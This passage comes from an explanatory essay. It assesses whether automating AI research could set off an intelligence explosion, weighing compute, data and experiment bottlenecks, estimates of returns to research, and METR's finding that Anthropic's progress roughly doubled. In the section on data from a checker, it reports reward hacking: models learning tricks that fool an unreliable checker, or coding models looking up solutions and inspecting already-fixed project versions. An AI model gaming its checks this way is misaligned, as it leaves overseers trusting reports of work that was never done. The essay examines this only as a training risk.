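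The dollar figures are very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the figure for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The starting record also included some work by earlier agents, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that METR hadn't tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were already available. The early flattening is better evidence for the model than the exact budgets are, but it comes from one contest and from AI models that others have since overtaken.

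The apple-picking model still allows for an intelligence explosion. In a second version, the robot grows taller by eating the apples, as an AI does when the improvements it finds go into its successor. If many apples hang just above its reach, it grows enough to pick those, and then the ones above them. If there is a gap, it has to wait until people have picked enough of the higher apples to help it across. Cunningham and Shetty write that an explosion requires each doubling of the AI's time horizon to improve its research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. Horizons have been doubling quickly, but people still do the research that AI can't, and companies add hardware every year, so we can't tell from the trend whether AI could sustain it alone.

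## Compute as a limit

If AI systems took over all the research at an AI company tomorrow, the company would still have the same chips. It would need them to run the automated researchers, test the researchers' ideas, and train the next model. A shortage of chips for any of these uses could stop the feedback loop, even if r were well above 1.

### Running the researchers

Having enough chips to run AI researchers looks like the smallest of these problems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies employ thousands today. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computation to run as current systems do. If it needed a hundred times as much, a million researchers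 would become ten thousand, which is still a large research workforce but no longer an overwhelming one.

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues report. That growth can't continue for long. If the share had reached 5%, for example, a further 20-fold increase would leave no compute for experiments or training.

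Running more AI researchers on the same hardware requires more efficient software. Cunningham and colleagues treat progress in making models cheaper to run as a separate feedback loop. In their model, this loop can start self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress even when the training-efficiency loop is too weak to do so alone. They think the running-cost loop is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT test ran out of cheap improvements after a few thousand dollars.

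### Testing their ideas

A million AI researchers would produce many ideas, and most would need testing. Experiments already take up most of the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

How much extra researchers would help without extra experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here it measures how easily research labor can replace experimental compute, rather than how easily AI work can replace human work. Suppose labor and compute count equally and both start at 1. A standard formula gives the speed of research as

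speed = (½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C is experimental compute and L is research labor. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2/(1/C + 1/L). With the same compute, ten times the labor makes research about 1.8 times as fast, since 2/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 1.8, and unlimited labor makes it only twice as fast. The table gives the speed for other values of σ, also with the same compute.

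| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | No limit |

Economists call the two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If they are complements, there is always a ceiling, though it may be high.

Even under a high ceiling, progress slows down, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If σ is 0.83, research can go at most 32 times as fast. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that efficiency would otherwise take six months to double. With unlimited AI labor, the first doubling would then take about six days. Each later doubling would take 41% longer than the one before, so the tenth would take more than four months. After about 14 months the software would be a thousand times as efficient, but its percentage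 growth rate would have fallen back to where it started and would keep falling.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware once AI can do all the research. If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1, as in the Jones model. If σ is 1, r times labor's share of the research input must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed human staff could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

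### What four companies bought

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If compute can easily replace labor, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labor and compute appear to be strong substitutes.

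They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. A company with ten times as many chips, whose final training runs are also ten times as large, can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, so labor was probably a poor substitute for experiments. The new estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

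The data don't show which assumption is right. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changes the result, which shouldn't happen if the version with raw compute is correct. But the version with near-frontier experiments relies on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption and puts training compute on both sides of the regression.

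The ratio is doubtful too. If 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, its ratio was nine to one, although the two sources may define training differently. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not affect either estimate of σ, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would affect both. The headcounts also include operations and product staff, some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess the mix of chips each company used.

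Experiments inside the companies would be much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labor and compute research teams get, possibly using AI agents as the labor to save money. A company could spend even less by asking its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### A threefold penalty

Compute could prevent an explosion even if σ is exactly 1, where there is no ceiling. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared.

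Ho and Whitfill also estimated the effect of a compute bottleneck, putting compute's share of AI research spending at about two-thirds and labor's at one-third. If σ is 1 and companies divide their money efficiently, doubling labor alone multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of only 26%. The effective r is then a third of the original estimate, falling from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. An explosion would require an r above 3 before this adjustment. Among the estimates for other kinds of software, only the one for SAT solvers, 3.54, is high enough.

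Faster software progress would offset some of the penalty. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, efficiency tripled every year while compute grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold, which gives an r just below 1 before the penalty. In February 2026, Ho, writing for Epoch AI, guessed that software progress was closer to tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Using tenfold instead doubles r to about 2, which the penalty reduces to about 0.7. Efficiency would have to rise more than thirtyfold a year for the effective r to pass 1, which is within Ho's range but well above the central guess.

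### Smaller and better experiments

Skeptics about a software explosion have often borrowed their estimates of σ from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. Estimates from the wider economy imply limits from 2 to about 100 times the present speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that these figures apply to AI.

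Economists typically estimate σ from data where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could multiply labor by thousands or millions. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while an AI company would be getting smarter and faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. σ also tends to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Factories may need years to do this, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

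These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed figures, but the first reason could also mean the figures are too high. A laboratory may replace compute with labor easily at first, then find it much harder once a million researchers are waiting for chips.

Forethought also argues that fixed compute can support a growing number of experiments, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A skeptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that the compute each one needs grows along with the largest models. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. The number fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

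This is strong evidence against the case where σ is zero and near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, because progress should then have fallen along with the number of experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the research workforce was growing quickly and the larger training runs may have produced some of the measured progress.

With abundant labor, AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by designing it far more carefully, stopping it early if it looks unpromising, and rewriting the code so that each run needs fewer chips. How much this helps depends on research taste, which was the weak point of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Better agents might learn which small tests to trust, and that would help as much as adding a large number of chips.

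Forethought finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up AI software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the limit is below thirtyfold. This is largely why it puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. It argues that within this range, limited compute would make little difference until AI labor had grown enormously. But in the table above, a thousand times the labor makes research 10 times as fast at the bottom of the range and 32 times as fast at the top. Both are large speedups, but the faster one would leave everyone else much less time to react.

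The case for a high ceiling therefore depends a good deal on intuition about researchers who don't exist yet, and Forethought accepts that a skeptic could believe in a lower ceiling. Forethought is more cautious in its forecast than in its arguments, and gives a 10–40% chance that better software could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. (Effective training compute is the computation that the old software would have needed for the same result.) Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of something similar in the Epoch AI piece.

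### Improvements that need bigger training runs

After a successful experiment, the company still has to train a model, and some improvements achieve little unless the training run is very large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this was true of the most important improvements of the past decade.

An earlier study had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the improvements combined made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

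The gains were much larger in bigger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. If the trend is extended to training runs of 2023 size, an early version of the transformer is about 350 times as efficient. The advantage grew as developers trained bigger models, without their having to invent anything more.

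The other large gain came from a better balance between model size and training data, and it also depended on scale. With smaller improvements included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from the two changes that depended on scale.

A developer that adopted the transformer but never bought another chip would have missed most of these gains. Estimates of r usually credit research with all the measured progress in efficiency, so if growing compute was responsible for much of it, these estimates are too high. The dependence on compute also makes small experiments less useful. A change that would be excellent in a huge training run may look mediocre or even harmful in a small one, and an AI limited to small experiments would discard it.

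Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which a system's capability is

capability = T × min(A, T)

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable. Raising A from 100 to a million adds no capability until the developer also increases T.

The evidence for the real effect is weaker than a figure like 88% suggests. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate very far to reach the training runs of 2023, and a small error in the slope of the trend would become a large error at that scale. They ran no experiments on better training data and left out reinforcement learning. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which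 is hard to explain if nearly all progress needs bigger training runs.

There may be another reason the biggest improvements depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of it and had little incentive to find ones suited to a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, or if a company told its AI to improve itself using only the company's existing chips, researchers or the AI might find different improvements. Academic laboratories already look for algorithms that work well with limited compute to some extent, because they can't afford large training runs.

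This explanation is plausible, and academic laboratories offer a rough check on it. Many researchers have had small budgets and good reasons to make small training runs more efficient. According to Cunningham and colleagues, work by Gundlach and colleagues implies that efficiency rose about 1.5-fold a year at small scale (doubling about every 20 months) and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier (doubling about every nine months). Progress without bigger training runs was slower, but it continued. An r calculated from the small-scale rate would be less than half as large as one calculated from the frontier rate.

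### Buying more chips

An AI company that runs short of compute can try to buy more. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to make better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with technological ones, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software might speed up chip design, for example, and better chips would then speed up software research.

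In the model by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A related model by Cunningham and colleagues adds up the strengths of the loops. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops total 0.4, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 could. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years.

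An earlier piece from Forethought put the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress at roughly 50% for software alone, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. The loops most likely to work are also the slowest. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

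Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a company has to wait for different amounts of compute:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
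| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time and, if the trend continued, would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until about 2035. It also expected investors to slow the expansion, because they would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earned than pay for a thousandfold increase at once.

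The slowdown wasn't obvious in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that global AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. But AI companies were paying for their expansion mainly with investors' money, because their revenue didn't cover their spending even though it had roughly tripled each year. The economic loop therefore depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns. Optimism can push spending ahead of revenue, and a disappointing year could sharply reduce spending even if the research was going well.

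Spending also can't keep tripling every year for very long unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. A company that spent $15 billion on chips and then tripled its spending every year would be spending more than $3.6 trillion a year five years later. Opposition from local residents is a more immediate problem. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues.

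An AI that was superb at AI research could avoid some of these delays by designing better chips for existing factories to make. But to get a power plant built, it would need money, contractors and permits, which would take either some of the other skills Bostrom lists or help from people who had them.

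## Data as a limit

Even with unlimited chips, a self-improving AI would need data to train its successor. Pretraining uses text, and the supply of human writing is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at around 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If trends continued, they expected language models to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

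Later stages of training need worked examples, which companies pay experts to write. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models step by step. Reinforcement learning needs environments where a model can act, along with tasks and a way to score its attempts. One environment might be a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and tests that check whether the fix works. Another might be an imitation of Airbnb, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

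Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter and found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make. An imitation website costs about $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

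A developer can reuse an environment for later models, but its tasks become less useful as models improve. The usual training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted an initial success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success, compared with only 6% at a success rate of 0.1%. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. So a better model needs harder tasks, and an AI whose improvement kept accelerating would need them at an ever faster rate.

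### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Estimates of r usually attribute rising efficiency to better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the gain came from better data. One of Millidge's examples is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 had more data, including vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what people test. Llama 2 probably still knows more about obscure forum posts, which benchmarks don't cover.

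Millidge admits that the argument is in theory "just vibes" and proposes settling it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. A small-scale test of this kind, using published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, supported the argument. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, small models probably benefit more from clean text than large ones do. Some of the newer recipes were also valuable mainly because they stopped very large training runs from breaking down, which a small test can't measure.

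A self-improving AI could repeat some of these gains but not others, a distinction Millidge doesn't draw. Filtering is close to a one-time gain. If a tenth of the text on the web is worth training on, a perfect filter makes training about ten times as efficient, and then there is nothing left to filter. Someone can always make more new environments and expert examples, but each costs money and covers only some skills.

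This could lower r substantially. In the small test, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gains, measured in doublings. If two-thirds of all past progress had come from cleaning that nobody can repeat, Tadepalli's central estimate of r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36. That is too pessimistic, because the people who cleaned the data could move on to other improvements, and not all the data gains came from cleaning. Epoch AI also doubts that data explains all the progress. Some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress.

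### Making the same text go further

Better algorithms can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the 22,000-fold efficiency estimate that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain. They fitted an equation to about 231 language models, which in simplified form is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the effective number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the effective amount of training text. An improvement that lets a model learn as much from half the text counts as doubling D.

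Their central estimates imply that the text needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months, while the model size needed halved only about every twelve years. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck. If models really learned twice as much from each token every nine months, 300 trillion tokens would last much longer than they seem likely to.

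But this split between text and model size is much less certain than the overall gain, because neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, although the combined saving in compute is. The equation also can't separate the effect of a better algorithm from that of better text, since both raise D. Ho and colleagues mention a model whose training text was changed to include Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, with no increase in the total amount. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of words it was choosing between at each step, fell from 8.27 to 5.59.

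So some of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured may be the data progress that Millidge describes. They also tested how well models predicted ordinary text, a measure that would miss much of the benefit of training on mathematics and code. Their result therefore doesn't refute Millidge and is only weak evidence that the supply of data will keep up.

A shortage of text may still not matter much to the feedback loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. This is a good answer to concerns about the quantity of data, but quality is a harder problem because an AI that has surpassed human experts can't learn much more by copying them.

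### Data from a checker

Forethought calls the best data that people can readily supply the "human-quality ceiling". Beyond that ceiling, an AI would have to make better data itself. Where a program can check the answers, it could do so as follows:

1. Set a problem that is easier to make than to solve. Breaking a working program, for example, is easier than repairing it, and the program's tests already exist.
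2. Have the model attempt the problem many times, and train it on the attempts that the checker accepts.
3. Set harder problems for the improved model and start again.

The model can learn from its own answers because the checker adds information the model didn't have. Suppose the model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one right answer. The checker picks out that answer, and training on it makes the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt.

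An AI can also make better training examples by thinking for longer. It might spend an hour on a problem, then train its successor to reach the same answer in a minute. This resembles distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with only 3% as much training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. DistilBERT also had a better model to copy, whereas the best model the most advanced AI in the world can learn from is itself with more time to think.

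Self-play keeps training tasks from becoming too easy as a model improves. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. Developers can do something similar with language models by having one copy set problems for another and rewarding the first for problems that the second solves only some of the time.

### What goes wrong without one

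Suppose each generation of a model instead trains on 1,000 unchecked documents written by the one before, and a fact initially appears in one of every 1,000 documents. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the next 1,000 documents will contain the fact. Once it has disappeared, no later generation can recover it. After ten generations, about 84% of such facts will be gone.

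Researchers call this loss of rare material "model collapse". Real training sets are far larger, which slows the loss, and developers can keep the original human text in the mix so that models can relearn rare facts. Forethought notes that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human data. A checker is of limited help because it can reject a wrong proof but can't bring back a method of proof that the model has stopped trying.

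An unreliable checker can also teach the model to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task. Suppose a model solves a task on 2% of its attempts, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 correct answers and about 10 wrong ones will pass, so about a third of the answers that training reinforces are wrong. Random mistakes like these may do limited harm. But if a trick fools the checker every time, the model will probably learn the trick before it learns the task.

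Reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without solving it as intended, was the top quality concern among the people Barber and Denain interviewed. A coding model might look up the solution online or inspect a later version of the project where the bug is already fixed. One founder said that guarding against this took many rounds of revision.

Essays, strategies and research plans can't be checked by running tests, so developers may use another AI as the judge. But Hong found that models tend to rate their own output above better human work. A self-improvement loop with such a judge could make the model steadily better at producing what it already rates highly. SemiAnalysis reports that early reasoning models struggled to improve in areas where it was less clear what to reward. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, lists the quality of feedback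 and independent validation among the main constraints on self-improvement. It finds that some systems have improved how they make later updates, but only in limited settings, and that none has shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Supplying data for AI research

Data is less of a limit for AI research than for most fields, because an AI company can watch its models do real research every day, see where they fail, and build tasks to correct those failures. There is already a market for such tasks. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered to pay for AI research environments, including the NanoGPT speedrun.

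A training run in that contest takes under two minutes, so one set of machines can score 64 attempts in about two hours. If each attempt needed a three-month training run, scoring 64 of them one after another would take 16 years. Scores also vary by chance between runs, so an AI rewarded for a single good run might be learning from luck. A careful developer would repeat each run several times, which takes more compute.

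Forethought accepts that there is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research taste, which makes judgment harder to teach. If skills learned through reinforcement learning don't transfer well between tasks, companies may have to build training environments for most of the research process, or record their researchers' screens as data. That could delay when AI matches human researchers.

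Today's models can work with the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and its successors might be worse at working with the new design than with the old one. A few papers by the inventor wouldn't be enough, because models need far more examples than people do. The AI would have to write a large and varied body of material itself, extra work that Forethought calls the "paradigm tax".

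Forethought argues that neither this tax nor the human-quality ceiling would stop progress from accelerating, because each would slow every stage by about the same proportion. For example, if each step of progress takes 80% as long as the one before, a lack of human data that makes every step 50% longer leaves that ratio unchanged. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

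The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the handicap staying the same. If the handicap grew by 30% at each step, each step would take 4% longer than the last, and progress would slow down instead of exploding. A constant handicap is plausible for work that a computer can score quickly, because a better model can also write harder tasks. It is less plausible for judgments about which ideas will work in a very large model, because the useful data come from large experiments, so the supply depends on compute.

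Millidge is more pessimistic. If developers need experts to cover one skill after another by hand, then today's models still lack something essential about how to learn, and they seem unlikely to bootstrap themselves suddenly to superintelligence. This is a reasonable criticism of the models, but an automated researcher could work on that very weakness. Forethought expects it to look for a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. (Whether such an algorithm could master skills outside AI research without contact with the real world is a separate question.)

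A program can partly check the search for that algorithm by counting how many examples a new method needs to reach a given score. A self-improving AI could therefore probably make most of its own data for engineering, and much of the data it needed to find better ways of learning. It would have much more trouble producing data showing which results from small models also hold in full-sized ones.

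## What has been measured so far

To test whether an AI's improvements compound, some researchers have built small systems that rewrite themselves. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It is a coding agent made of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and controls how it works. The agent edits that program, tests the new version on coding problems, and adds it to an archive if it still works. It then picks a version from the archive to modify next. On problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, its score rose from 20% to 50%. The language model never changed, so the whole gain came from changes to the program, such as having the model make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

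In July 2026, AIDE², a self-improving system from the company Weco, ran for eight days without human help and kept seven improvements.

Improvements compound only if the improved system is better at making the next improvement. A rising score or a list of improvements doesn't show this, because an agent could raise its score for a while by finding one good change after another without getting better at improving programs. Suppose the original agent and the improved one each get a copy of the same program and $1,000 to spend on improving it. The improved agent has become a better improver only if it raises the program's score by more than the original does, for example by six points rather than four. Even then, its advantage would have to keep growing fast enough to make up for the remaining improvements being harder to find.

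Zhang and colleagues ran something close to this test, a comparison run in which the original agent made all the modifications instead of each version modifying itself. That run made less progress, so some of the gain in coding skill carried over to self-modification. But this was a favorable case, because modifying the agent is itself a coding task. The agent also couldn't train a better language model, and most progress at AI companies comes from training better models.

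AI companies train better models, but they can't rerun the past year with last year's AI to see how much difference the new AI made. The nearest public equivalent is METR's pilot study of a single eight-hour task, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with a newer Claude model as with an older one. Most other evidence about the companies comes from how much code they produce, what their employees report, and how fast their models improve.

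### Code and self-reports

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its products and research software. This share is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. An engineer who could write a program in two hours saves no time if they spend an hour describing it to Claude and another hour checking the result, even though Claude wrote all the code.

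Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

There is still something to learn from the figure. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, with code counting for a third:

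output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output doubles. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises about 1.6 times.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that several standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. That is doubtful, because maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing AI code that METR examined. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

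Employees asked how much AI helps them may overstate the gain by counting work they wouldn't have done without it. An engineer might use Claude to make twenty charts in an hour, which would have taken ten hours by hand, and report a tenfold speed-up. Without Claude, the engineer would have made only two charts. The other eighteen may be useful, but they aren't worth the nine hours they would have taken by hand.

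People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's experiment from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR started a larger experiment that August with newer tools, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, a problem that grows as the tools improve. METR (2026) concluded that these refusals probably made the measured benefit too small, since the developers who gained most were likely to stay away.

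Self-reports also vary widely. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged the staff survey in it to be weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

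### Anthropic's doubling

METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving and published its assessment on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

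METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year brings roughly as much progress as two years used to.

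The result depends on which models one includes and what shape one expects the trend to have. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic's newest internal models were added. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with Claude's help and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well.

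| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including internal ones | 1.9 |
| Estimate before the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 after the jump |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |

The figure of 1.4 falls outside the confidence interval for 1.9, so the choice of models matters more here than chance variation in the scores. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

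A jump would also mean something different from a steeper slope. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, and a company that starts training larger models may get one big improvement without becoming any faster at research. But dprkay's version still requires a steeper slope after the jump.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considers that figure very uncertain. If progress has doubled, 80% would mean that AI has added 80% to the old pace and everything else has added 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

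After the assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed another cause in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Coding agents were then too weak to have done much of the research. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025.

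This explanation is good because it covers both companies with one cause that certainly existed. Epoch AI found that several changes came together in 2024, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more inference compute, so "reasoning" may be a label for all of them. The explanation is harder to reconcile with the judgment of METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. METR's reasons are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

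More time would help distinguish the two explanations. A new training method could double the slope once without raising it further, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. If AI researchers are causing the acceleration and getting better, the slope should keep getting steeper, unless ideas become harder to find at least as fast as the researchers improve.

The redactions cover the evidence that would be most useful here. METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Halfway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member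 had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

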